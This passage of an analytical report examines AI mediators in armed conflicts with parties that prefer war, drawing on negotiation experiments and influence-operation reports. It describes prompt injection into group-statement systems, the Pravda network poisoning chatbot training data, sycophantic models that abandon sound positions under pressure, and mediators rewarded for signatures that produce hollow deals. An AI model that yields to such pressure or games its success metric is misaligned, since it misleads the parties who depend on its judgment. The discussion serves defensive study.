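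The ratings also rose with participants' reported frustration. This is useful when people are losing their tempers, but it could make a model slow to notice a calm party that has no intention of settling, such as an inside spoiler whose delegates stay polite. Here too, both sides lost their bonus if talks broke down, so the model had no such party to detect.

#### Agreeing too much before the talks

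Mediators often meet each party alone before the talks begin, and an AI can do harm at this stage by being too agreeable. The *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* used GPT-4o to prepare students for a dispute between roommates. In the first experiment, 20 students talked to it for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Afterward, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that everyone could benefit.

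But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. Students also rated how important chores, guests and quiet hours were to them, from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.20 after they talked to the AI and fell by an average of 0.36 after they talked to a human. The AI may have made students more attached to their positions just before they would have had to compromise.

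The designers then told the model to challenge vague answers, ask how the roommates might see things, and check whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made a second model stricter about which messages it let through. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, though the group was small.

The roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so no one could refuse anything. The designers had also made sure that a deal could benefit everybody. The risk may be greater with an armed movement. If an AI mediator tells a commander in private that a demand is understandable, the commander may take this as support, and the other side may hear about it. An AI adviser that works for one side has even more reason to agree with its user.

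### Parties with instructions to be difficult

In simulations, researchers can control how stubborn the parties are. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built from 330 real civil disputes in China. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 played the parties and the mediator in more than 14,000 simulated mediations. The mediator proposed a solution, the parties bargained over it for up to five rounds, and the mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final version.

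The researchers gave some parties one of five styles of handling conflict, taken from a standard questionnaire. A competing party puts its own interests first and tries to dominate. An avoiding party withdraws from the conflict. An accommodating party puts the other side's interests first. A compromising party looks for a middle way, and a collaborating party looks for a solution that fully satisfies everyone.

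| Style | Success when one party has it | Success when all parties have it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| No style assigned | 82% | 82% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

A single competing party cut the success rate from 82% to 29%. Parties that avoided the conflict also blocked many settlements, but they were harder to recognise as a threat. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model rated the risk of a lawsuit at 24 when parties had no assigned style, 64 when everyone competed, and only 25.5 when everyone avoided the conflict, even though most mediations in that last group had failed. A mediator in a war could similarly misjudge a movement that stops answering messages, since it may have lost interest in fighting or be preparing an attack.

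Accommodating parties nearly always accepted the final proposal but were slightly less satisfied with it than parties with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. The success rate has a more serious weakness for peace mediation, because it counts every acceptance as a success, even when a party accepts the terms intending to break them later.

A competing party in AgentMediation also has instructions on how to behave but no stated reason to prefer a lawsuit to a settlement. So the 29% shows what happens when one party bargains hard, and some of the failed disputes may well have had a solution that everyone would have preferred to court.

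#### Harder disputes in 2026

In *SoCRATES*, the most demanding of these tests, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) had AI models search for real conflicts in eight fields, including international disputes, and turn them into fictional scenarios. They kept only the 40 scenarios in which AI parties failed to agree three times in a row without a mediator. Eight AI mediators then handled each scenario under 15 conditions, such as an added third party or more emotional parties. The mediators had to work out from the conversation what each party wanted, unlike those in the jersey dispute.

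The main measure, consensus gain, is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes. If the parties reach an agreement score of 0.4 out of 1 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has removed 0.2 of the remaining 0.6, a gain of 33%. The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4%. All eight mediators together averaged 25.9% overall and 22.2% in international disputes. The mediators were mostly small or open models, so these results probably understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 could do.

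When the researchers told the parties to compete, the mediators' gains fell by 19 to 64 percentage points. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop. Its gains in these disputes were normally about 56%, so a 64-point drop implies that competing parties ended up further apart with its help than without it. Gains also fell sharply when the parties were accommodating, so hostility is not the only thing that makes mediation difficult.

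The two mediators that intervened most often, on nearly a third of the parties' turns, had the lowest average gains. When parties were competing, avoiding or accommodating, interventions worked best fairly early, before positions hardened.

This test comes closer than the others to including a party with a reason to refuse. Each party could walk out and had a private fallback if the talks failed. But Yun and colleagues designed the disputes to be resolvable and didn't assign a value to the fallbacks, so the score can't show whether a party was right to refuse. A mediator would get no credit for correctly concluding that no deal was possible.

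Another 2026 test, *ProMediConv*, has a model sort statements from legal disputes by how the parties are behaving. The most resistant category covers parties that deny all responsibility, refuse to discuss the matter or keep insisting on their own view. An AI adviser could use such categories to notice when a party's position changes, but a frightened movement and one that expects to win could both fall into the same category.

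### Anger and a better alternative

A version of the jersey dispute shows the difference between an angry party and one that prefers war. Suppose the seller would earn $2 from a deal and nothing from walking away, but is so angry that accepting feels $3 worse. The deal then feels like a $1 loss, so the seller walks away. If a mediator reduces the effect of the anger to $1, the deal feels like a $1 gain and the seller accepts.

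Now suppose the seller would get $4 by walking away and $2 from the deal. Even a calm seller will refuse the deal, so the mediator can make the conversation more pleasant without bringing a settlement closer.

There is some evidence that AI mediators help when every party might settle, but almost none that they help when one party never will. The same skills could even do harm in that case. A mediator that keeps suggesting trade-offs may persuade the willing side to make one concession after another, and a calmer conversation may make the unwilling party look more sincere than it is.

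### An experiment with a party that prefers no deal

Researchers could test the second situation with a fairly small change to these experiments: paying some people for refusing. Suppose two people, A and B, negotiate over how to divide $10. If they fail to agree, B gets $3, and A gets $3 in half the pairs and $8 in the other half. Only A knows which amount A would get, and A may lie about it.

When A's fallback is $3, both players do better with any deal that gives A between $3 and $7. When A's fallback is $8, no deal can satisfy both, because B will not accept one that gives A more than $7. The researchers would also make half the A players angry, for example with an insulting message at the start, so that the mediator couldn't use anger as a clue to A's fallback.

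| | A is calm | A is angry |
|---|---|---|
| **A gets $3 without a deal** | Help them find terms | Calm A, then help them find terms |
| **A gets $8 without a deal** | Recognise that no split will work | Calm A, but still recognise that no split will work |

Each pair would have an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or no mediator. The researchers would use the agreement rate only for pairs that could reach a deal. In the other pairs, they would record how long the mediator kept the talks going and how much it encouraged B to make offers. They could make delay costly by deducting 20 cents from B for every round.

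Halfway through, each mediator would also estimate the chance that a deal was possible. The researchers could score each estimate by its squared error, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if a deal is possible and 0.64 if it isn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so if a mediator can't average below 0.25, its estimates provide no useful information about A.

#### Guarantors and broken promises

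The mediator should also be able to ask for outside help. In some pairs, a third person could play a custodian who can cut A's fallback from $8 to $5, at some expense. This would make room for deals that give A between $5 and $7. A good mediator would ask for the cut when A's fallback was high, but not when A was merely angry. The custodian would decide whether to make it, as a government would in a real conflict.

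A second stage could test for inside spoilers. After signing, B would give up some protection, and A would then secretly choose whether to keep or break the agreement. Some A players would earn more by breaking it. Before the signing, the mediator could propose inspections or smaller steps. The researchers would count both the agreements signed and those that survived. In other pairs, B could have the chance to cheat, so an A player might refuse to sign out of fear, and a mediator that treated every refusal as greed would do badly.

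The experiment would need more people than the jersey study. If half of the pairs that could agree fail to without a mediator, researchers would need roughly 90 such pairs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate to 30%, and nearly 400 to detect a drop to 40%. They could work out the details cheaply with AI players, but the main test should use people, because a model told to prefer $8 may not bargain like a person who will actually receive it.

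Researchers can use money in an experiment to represent a commander's diamond income, but not hatred or a belief that only total victory counts. For a more realistic test, they could give an AI adviser the documents that mediators had at the time, in date order, from Angola in 1992 and Mozambique in 1994. At each date, the adviser would estimate the chance that UNITA or RENAMO would return to war. The researchers would have to disguise the names and places thoroughly, because the models' training data includes the outcomes in both countries.

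## How could a party that wants war exploit or mislead an AI mediator?

In a live war, a party that prefers to fight may join the talks for what it can gain from them, and it may lie to the mediator, whereas nobody wrote the documents from Angola or Mozambique to fool an AI. Parties have long used talks this way and lied to human mediators, and some of the same tricks work on AI systems in other settings. Hardly anyone has tested them on an AI mediating an armed conflict, so most of what follows about AI mediators is inference.

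### Talks that buy time

A losing party can agree to talks, use the lull in fighting to rest and resupply its army, and then find a reason to leave. Eric Min, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compiled data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, including more than 1,700 battles and 189 periods of negotiation. Min distinguishes sincere negotiations, which are good-faith attempts to find a political agreement, from insincere ones, which a party uses to deflect political pressure, blame the other side or gain time to rearm.

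McInerny's *Negotiation as a tool of war* (2025) reports Min's finding that when talks failed to end a war, the fighting afterwards tended to favour the attacked state, and its results came closer to what the two sides' pre-war strength would have predicted. Failed talks also tended to make wars longer. Min's earlier summary, *Negotiation in War*, adds that talks in wars since 1945 made combat less intense, and prolonged the war when the attacker had the advantage.

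This is what we would expect if the weaker side used talks to recover, but it isn't proof, because an attacker's advantage from surprise fades with time anyway. The side that gains may also be the victim of an invasion, stalling until help arrives, so stalling alone doesn't show that a party wants the war to go on. Min thinks the findings also apply to civil wars, where rebels are often much weaker than the government, but the data cover only wars between states. Talks often do succeed in the end. According to Min's *Words of War*, two-thirds of interstate wars ended in a negotiated agreement.

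Min also argues that insincere talks have become more common since 1945, because international organisations and norms now press the parties to negotiate. Parties that negotiate because of this pressure, regardless of what is happening on the battlefield, can use the talks for other purposes. An AI mediator could make this easier. It is available at any hour, costs little to run and can always produce another proposal, so one delegate with a laptop might keep a peace process going for months. This is a guess, since there is no documented case.

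Suppose a movement values winning the war at 1 and loses 0.01 for each month of talks. Each month also gives it time to train enough fighters to raise its chance of winning by three percentage points. It gains a net 0.02 a month by talking, so it has no reason to finish the talks. If inspections and limits on troop movements cut the monthly rise in its chance of winning to half a percentage point, it loses a net 0.005 a month by stalling.

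The best safeguard is to make a pause for talks less useful for war. An AI adviser can help by comparing the record of the talks with troop movements, so that the mediator notices if a party asks for a recess whenever its reinforcements are moving. Monitors can also help, but they need access, and negotiating their terms can delay a truce that civilians need at once. A firm deadline has a different drawback, because a party that wants the talks to fail only has to wait for it.

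### Finding out what the other side would accept

Each side tells the mediator things in confidence that its enemy would like to know. In the earlier example, if A discovers that B would concede 0.7, A can hold out for nearly all of that. A party that has already decided to fight could learn something more useful, such as which enemy commanders are tired of the war or which town the enemy is afraid of losing.

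The information could leak through a security breach or through the conversation itself. If a party suggests many proposals and the mediator responds more favorably to some of them, the pattern reveals something about the other side's limits. Human mediators can make the same mistake, but a model may answer far more hypothetical questions in an afternoon than a person would.

There are no public reports of a party exploiting or misleading an AI mediator, but there is some evidence of how much such a system could infer about the parties. In the experiment with roommates, the AI in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* inferred what students cared about with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. If a system could estimate a delegation's priorities that well, an enemy who obtained the system's notes would have a guide to the delegation's weak points.

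For *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), Ma, Su and colleagues interviewed 13 people who negotiate in conflict zones, for example to get aid through. Some already used ChatGPT, although negotiators did not yet understand the privacy policies well enough. Ma and colleagues suggest that organisations run models on their own computers to prevent security breaches. This takes money and technical staff, and it would not stop leaks through conversation.

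A mediation team could guard against leaks of that kind by using two separate systems, so that the one talking to A has never seen what B said in confidence. But then neither system can spot a trade that depends on both sides' secrets. A human who sees both sides' confidences could look for such trades, or could use a familiar procedure from commercial mediation and put one proposal to both sides at once, announcing the result only if both accept. A party that refuses learns nothing about the other's answer. To find out that the other side refused, it would have to accept the terms itself, which is risky if it doesn't want a deal. The mediator gets only a few attempts, though, and a yes or no doesn't explain what was wrong with the proposal.

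### Demands that sound reasonable

Parties can also use AI to improve their own proposals. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian envoy, discussed this on 27 November 2026 at an AI conference in Moscow held by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. 24 Канал quotes him as saying that one can ask a model how to make an agreement "reflect the Russian position more", and how to argue for Russia's concerns more strongly and resolve them. The Russian news site Life.ru reports that he also suggested having a model draft an agreement from data that the user supplies, and warned that people must check the results and make the decisions. Dmitriev did not name the model he uses. The quoted remarks describe what one could ask a model, so they don't show how much of any Russian proposal came from AI.

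None of this is evidence of bad faith. Delegations have long employed lawyers to make drafts favour their side, and a party that wants to settle has as much reason to argue well as one that doesn't. Ukraine's negotiators could ask a model the same question about their own concerns.

Still, such use could make a party's demands weaker evidence of its aims. In Cambodia, Akashi concluded from the Khmer Rouge's demands that they would destroy the agreement. A model could help a party with similar aims word its demands more carefully. For example, a clause providing for inspections "by mutual consent and with full respect for sovereignty" sounds fair but lets either army refuse every inspection. Nobody outside the delegations knows whether a party has used AI in this way.

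An AI adviser can counter it by first setting the arguments aside and listing, for each clause, what either side could do the day after signing without breaking the text. The mediator should still read the arguments afterwards, because they may reveal a fear that someone could address. This takes time. A party may also resent the suspicion, so the adviser should check everyone's drafts the same way.

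### Forged documents and invented experts

A party can also plant false evidence. A forged order to attack civilians could persuade the other side to leave the talks, and an AI that summarises hundreds of documents a day might pass it on as fact.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two operations of roughly this kind, though they targeted the public and the press rather than mediators (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used an invented identity to run a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. They recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for and did much of the organisation's research in good faith. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false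 claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), false stories in established media seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Such stories may also be more dangerous to an AI adviser if it gives established outlets more weight when it searches the web.

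A false expert could mislead an adviser in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A party does not need state backing to run such a campaign. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small organisations and even individuals can now produce strong propaganda with ordinary computers.

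Researchers can sometimes trace such material. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined French articles attributed to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, and found direct evidence that a language model had helped to fabricate them. The researchers also looked for signs typical of propaganda, such as vague wording and too few sources. These methods work better on a large collection of texts than on a single document. A text isn't false just because AI wrote it, since honest delegations also use AI to translate and draft.

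An AI adviser should mark a document as unverified until someone has traced it to its origin and found separate confirmation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that malicious operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. A leaked memo and the news site that confirms it may therefore come from the same people.

Checking takes time, and people can die because of the delay. In January 1994 the informant in Kigali was also a single, unconfirmed source. An adviser should therefore send any report of an imminent attack to a human at once, labeled "unverified". The human can alert monitors or help civilians leave without accusing anyone. Even after careful checking, a party can now dismiss a genuine order or recording as an AI forgery.

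### Propaganda in the sources AI relies on

A party can spread its story online for AI systems to pick up, instead of handing the mediator a false document. Models are trained on web pages, and many also search the web when they answer.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) summarises the best-known case. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and investigators think its main aim was to get them into AI training data. A 2025 audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. The auditors asked specifically about those stories, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower. Developers have also replaced most of the models since then.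 But a mediator in a war often has to ask about contested claims like these.

The developers of TildeOpen, a model designed to represent languages more equally, excluded websites on public blacklists, on their own blacklist, and under EU sanctions from its training data. This filtering suits mediation poorly because a mediator needs to know what each side claims, and a system that leaves out one side's media will look biased to that side. An AI mediator should probably be allowed to use such sites as evidence of a party's position, but never as evidence of what happened.

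Blacklists also miss a story once ordinary people repeat it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a campaign uses AI to write many versions of a message and real people post them from their own accounts. It warns that a sustained campaign could gradually bias later AI systems. This prediction is based on research into how bad content contaminates training data, and nobody has yet observed it in a war.

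### Manipulated consultations

The online consultations in Yemen and Libya showed mediators what some of the public wanted. A party that opposes a ceasefire could distort the results of such a consultation by adding fake participants. If 700 of 1,000 real participants support a ceasefire, adding 500 fake participants who all oppose it would make support appear to be 47% instead of 70%.

No published study seems to have measured how parties exploit or mislead an AI mediator in a peace process. The nearest evidence comes from social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Such code would help anyone trying to flood a consultation.

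Recruiting participants through NGOs, as the UN did in Yemen, makes flooding harder but narrows the range of people who take part. Checking identities would allow wider recruitment, but people who live under an armed group may not answer honestly if their names could reach its commanders. Identity checks also would not stop cyborg propaganda, because the participants are real people. Mediators could recruit several groups through different channels and investigate large gaps between their answers. This costs more, and a gap may reflect a real difference of opinion.

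#### Strategic answers to systems that write group statements

Some AI systems go further and write a statement for the whole group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the best-known one, the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how participants would rank them, in effect simulating an election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner and rank the revised versions.

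*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system relies on sincere answers, and that participants could misstate their opinions or coordinate them. A very extreme opinion might also have more influence than a moderate one. A simpler system shows how a party can gain by exaggerating. Suppose it proposes the midpoint between two demands, and A wants 60 while B wants 40. If both are honest, it proposes 50. But if A asks for 80, it proposes the 60 A wanted.

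The Habermas Machine doesn't work by taking midpoints between participants' positions, and its rounds of criticism let them object to a skewed statement. Researchers have not fully tested how well this protects participants. In peace talks, a party that wants no agreement could exploit the safeguard by objecting to every version.

A participant can also submit text that contains instructions for the model, which researchers call prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks using data from a British deliberation experiment. Their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero's defence combined a detector, a step that converts each submission into a structured record of opinions, and further training of the model. Models that reasoned before writing were more resistant to the attacks.

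A human can also check the statement against the original submissions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who want participants to also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Comparing everything is easy with two delegations, but with thousands of public comments, people can check only a sample, and a structured record may lose the qualifications that made an opinion useful.

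### Models that agree too easily

A party may not have to deceive an AI mediator if it can get the AI to agree with it. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces it to training, in which developers reward the answers that people or a rating model approve of. People and rating models both sometimes prefer a polished answer that agrees with the user to a correct one that doesn't. Ordinary tests of helpfulness miss the problem because an agreeable answer looks helpful.

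*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) distinguishes several forms of sycophancy. The most useful to a hostile party is probably a model's tendency to abandon a sound position when a user keeps objecting without offering new facts or arguments. A delegate could try to get an inspection clause dropped this way. A model may also leave out an uncomfortable point, or hedge a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. An AI mediator could hedge about which side broke a ceasefire even after inspectors had confirmed it.

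In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested for a narrow kind of sycophancy, in which a model favors the user's own country. They gave seven openly available models legal scenarios in which one country harms another, with the user claiming to be a law student from one country or the other, and compared each model's answers to the two students. Only Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model, showed a statistically significant shift. Its answers leaned toward the student's own country in 21% of the comparisons and away from it in 9%. Stating a nationality therefore had little effect, but a negotiator would do much more than that, and the experiment did not include repeated pressure.

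When Abboud and colleagues swapped the attacker and the victim and kept every other fact the same, all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. They usually treated Ukraine more favourably than Russia, and Israel more favourably than Iran. Another AI model did the scoring, and these two leanings shrank when it couldn't see the countries' names. Even so, a party looking for an excuse to leave could cite such results to reject an AI mediator as biased, and it might be right. The mediation team can run the same swap on its own system before the talks. The test is easy to run, but it only detects bias, which someone then has to correct.

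A party can also use a model's agreement as an argument for its position. Life.ru reported that two days before the conference, Dmitriev supported a claim about Russia's energy supplies for AI by citing the chatbot Grok, which had ranked Russia first in the world. Without the wording of the question, nobody can tell how much the question shaped Grok's answer. A delegation could announce that the mediator's own AI had found its demand reasonable.

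Better instructions probably help. In the experiment with roommates, stricter instructions and checks made the AI much less agreeable, though students' trust in it no longer rose significantly. *Institutional AI* argues that instructions are not enough and that developers must change what training rewards. A mediation team can't do that, but it can require the AI to record what new information led to each change in a draft, and have a human review any change made without new information. This slows drafting, and it could make the AI too stubborn toward a party that has a fair complaint but no new information.

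### Why counting agreements favours hollow deals

A hollow deal is one that at least one party signs without meaning to carry it out. If developers judge an AI mediator by how many agreements it reaches, they give it a reason to produce such deals. It can make a disputed clause so vague that each side reads it differently, drop the clause, or keep asking the more willing side for concessions. All of this suits an inside spoiler, which wants a signature without the inspections that would expose it.

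Suppose a mediator can propose a draft with inspections or one without. The numbers here are invented:

| | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides sign | 90% | 50% |
| A signed agreement holds | 20% | 70% |
| **The parties sign and the agreement holds** | **18%** | **35%** |
| **The parties sign and the agreement collapses** | **72%** | **15%** |

An AI that maximises signatures chooses the draft without inspections. That draft is about half as likely to bring a lasting peace, and almost five times as likely to lead to a broken agreement. A broken agreement can be worse than none, because one side may already have disarmed.

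Nobody has shown that an AI mediator would do this in an armed conflict, but the existing tests would not detect it. Hale and Gratch told their mediators to help the two sides reach an agreement, preferably one that benefited both, and the game ended with the agreement. AgentMediation counted every acceptance as a success.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups with a high proportion of AI agents converged strongly, but on expressions that were more abstract and carried less information. To an outsider, this may look like any other consensus. The evidence is indirect because the agents were ordinary group members, not mediators, and the groups were developing shared expressions, not peace terms. It is only a reason to look for the same effect in AI-drafted agreements.

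Some vagueness is useful. The Good Friday Agreement was unclear about what would happen if paramilitary groups kept their weapons. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005, and the peace held. A rule against every vague clause might have prevented that agreement. It is better to check whether a clause would leave one side defenceless if the other read it in bad faith.

Developers could instead judge an AI mediator by whether its agreements last. But finding out takes years, there are few cases, and a war can restart for reasons unrelated to the text. In the meantime, they could check whether each important clause states who must act, by when, and who will verify it. An AI could learn to fill in those details without making the clause stronger, so experienced mediators would have to read a sample. Developers should also give the AI credit for correctly reporting that no safe deal is available.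 Under these standards it would produce fewer agreements, and some wars that a looser text might have ended would go on longer.

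## Who should decide that a party is a spoiler, and what should the AI then do?

An AI adviser may report that no safe deal is available because one party prefers war. Someone then has to decide whether to treat that party as a spoiler. A party treated this way can lose its seat and its recognition, and its members may be exposed to attack. The mediator who makes that judgment may also seem to have taken a side.

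### Can a mediator judge and stay impartial?

In both cases that Stedman counts as successes, outsiders took a position on which demands were legitimate, rejecting the Khmer Rouge's and accepting some of RENAMO's. In the three failures, outsiders never agreed on a position, and American officials in Angola treated legitimacy as irrelevant. Stedman adds that outsiders can't avoid judging, because doing nothing about an attack is also a judgment.

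Two successes are weak evidence for a rule. Stedman also counts a case as a success when the spoiler ends up weaker relative to its opponents, which isn't the same as peace.

The opposing view is that a mediator who judges the parties will lose their consent. A party that the mediator condemns may leave the talks, and then nobody can warn it, question it or arrange a prisoner exchange with it. Custodians with troops can continue their work after a quarrel with one party more easily than a mediator can.

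United Nations guidance offers a way to reconcile the two views. It defines impartiality as running a balanced process, treating everyone fairly and having no material interest in the outcome. This differs from neutrality, because UN mediators must uphold certain universal principles and may have to say so. The guidance advises mediators to tell the parties which laws and norms apply, keep public criticism to a minimum and speak frankly in private. They should also avoid becoming advocates, and can let civil society groups argue for the norms directly.

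A mediator can therefore tell a commander in private that shelling a market is a war crime, and still give that commander a full hearing. It helps to judge demands and acts instead of parties. A demand to expel civilians because of their ethnicity is unacceptable whoever makes it. An AI adviser could check every party's draft against the same list of norms, published by the mediator before the talks begin.

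### Whose warnings does a party believe?

Even a fair mediator may have trouble persuading a party that its enemy will fight. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would go to war. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to see the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

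Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning whether or not it was true. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milosevic had reason to believe it.

More surprisingly, Kydd's model implies that an unbiased mediator has the same problem as Haig. Suppose a rebel group thinks there is a 30% chance that the government will fight for a province. If the group stands firm, it gains 10 if the government gives way and loses 10 if the government fights, for an average gain of 4. A compromise is worth only 2, so the group stands firm. A mediator who cares only about preventing war would urge compromise whether or not the government would fight, so the rebels learn nothing from the advice. If the government was bluffing, a mediator who wanted the rebels to have the province would tell them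 to stand firm. So if that mediator advises compromise, they can infer that the government will fight.

The model covers only this part of a mediator's work. It also assumes the mediator doesn't have to rely on what the parties say. Kydd notes a rival account of Kosovo, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues find evidence for Kydd's argument about bias, but also describe ways for unbiased mediators to become credible.

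Taking a side can help a mediator with some tasks, but not with building trust between two parties. According to Kydd (2006), a mediator can build trust only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and isn't too averse to conflict. A mediator that favors one side or wants only cooperation fails. A reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

An AI mediator built to reach agreements looks a lot like Kydd's mediator who only wants to prevent war, so a commander has good reason to discount its warnings. To earn a reputation for honesty, it might have to tell a party when its enemy is bluffing, which could encourage an attack. It is probably safer for a government that the party trusts to deliver the warning. The AI can help by assembling evidence that this government can check.

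### Three imagined AI systems

In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) studied how using AI in a mediation might affect the mediator's judgment. They interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. The mediators averaged 13.6 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes.

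The mediators faced three difficulties at every stage of their work. They did a lot that nobody noticed, such as scheduling and keeping everyone calm. They had to improvise when their training didn't cover a situation. And they had to lead people they had no power over. Sixteen of them were interested in an AI co-mediator that could help without taking over.

The researchers then took three hard cases from the interviews and imagined an AI system for each. They didn't build or test any of the systems, so the failures they describe are predictions.

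#### A system that enforces the plan

A school mediator was working with Central American and Armenian students who had often fought violently. A junior co-mediator who shared the Central American students' background started using Spanish slang with them, then scolding them. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

The imagined system would help both mediators agree on a plan and alert them privately if either strayed from it. But it would flag the slang as a breach of neutrality, even though the slang also built rapport, and the mediators would then have to manage the software while managing the students.

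#### A system that maps every demand

A business mediator described a lawyer who came to posture rather than negotiate. Such lawyers may gain from delay because they charge for their time. The mediator kept the lawyer in the background and concentrated on the company's chief executive and finance chief.

Here the imagined system would show each side's position and the bargaining range on a screen. The researchers hoped that the lawyer's demands would stand out as extreme. But the system can't tell a bluff from a real need, so it would plot an extreme demand as a valid position and show less room for agreement than there is. The mediator could leave the misleading picture on the screen, or remove the demand and visibly take sides.

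A peace mediator would face the same problem with a delegate who demands more than the movement's leaders want. Labelling each position with who stated it, and on whose authority, would help a little. The mediator could then ask the leaders to confirm the demand, although they might be bluffing too.

#### A system that stops the mediation

Some divorce mediators accept cases involving domestic violence if the victim wants to go ahead. One mediator described clients who would give up some legal rights to get out of a marriage quickly.

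The third system would interview both partners, estimate the risk of violence and tell the mediator to stop if the risk passed a threshold. Even if the estimate was right, stopping could harm the victim, who would lose the quickest way out and face a long court battle. The system could also mistake a calm abuser for the cooperative partner and a frightened victim for the unstable one. Existing screening tools detect as few as 30% of cases.

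Before stopping peace talks to protect people, an AI mediator should ask those people what they want, if it can reach them safely.

#### Whose values come first?

Garcia Ayala and colleagues ask whether an AI system should put first the values of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client. Any choice will conflict with someone's values. The business model can also determine whose values come first without anyone noticing. If the developer charges per agreement, the system may favour whoever can decide fastest. If mediators rate the system, it may learn to agree with them.

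The parties' own aims can also change during a mediation, so a system that treats their opening demands as fixed would protect positions the talks are supposed to change.

Before peace talks begin, the mediator should settle these priorities in writing, show them to every party, and tell the parties who pays for the system and who can change its instructions. The values will still conflict, but a party can at least object before it relies on the system.

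The researchers end by suggesting narrower uses. A mediator could ask the system for any evidence that a session did or did not involve coercion, or ask what would happen if one party refused the terms. The mediator could also rehearse with simulated parties. In each case, the human asks the question and decides what to do with the answer.

### Who should have the authority?

#### AI as analyst only

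Atalan and colleagues recommend using AI to support work the mediator controls, starting with a small pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. They also recommend tests designed for mediation, as well as training and rules for users.

This arrangement leaves a person responsible for the decision. But that person may ignore a correct warning, as UN headquarters largely ignored the informant's warning in Rwanda. One remedy is to require a written answer to every serious warning, with a copy to someone outside the negotiating team.

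#### AI that mediates under supervision

One divorce mediator in the interviews imagined reading transcripts of AI-led sessions and stepping in only if there was a problem. Under this arrangement, an AI mediator could talk to many local commanders at once, in their own languages, but the supervisor might not keep up. Reading 40 conversations a day at half an hour each would take 20 hours, and the AI would already have sent its messages by the time the supervisor read them.

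The human should therefore approve certain messages in advance, including any that propose terms, make an accusation or pass on something another party said. The AI could arrange meetings and explain published documents without approval.

#### AI that excludes parties or stops talks

An AI mediator with the power to decide that a party is a spoiler and expel it could act quickly. But it could easily expel parties that would settle, because warning signs are often wrong when few parties are committed to war. A party that wanted the talks to end could also trigger an expulsion on purpose.

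*AI Mediation*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes a case in which two sides agreed to accept a chatbot's figure if they stayed deadlocked. A landlord wanted $550,000 from a tenant's guarantor, who refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept it secret while the two sides went back to bargaining. They settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000. This worked because both sides had consented and could accept an amount between their positions. A party that rejects settlement is unlikely to agree to such an arrangement, and its exclusion would happen without its consent.

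#### The people who should decide

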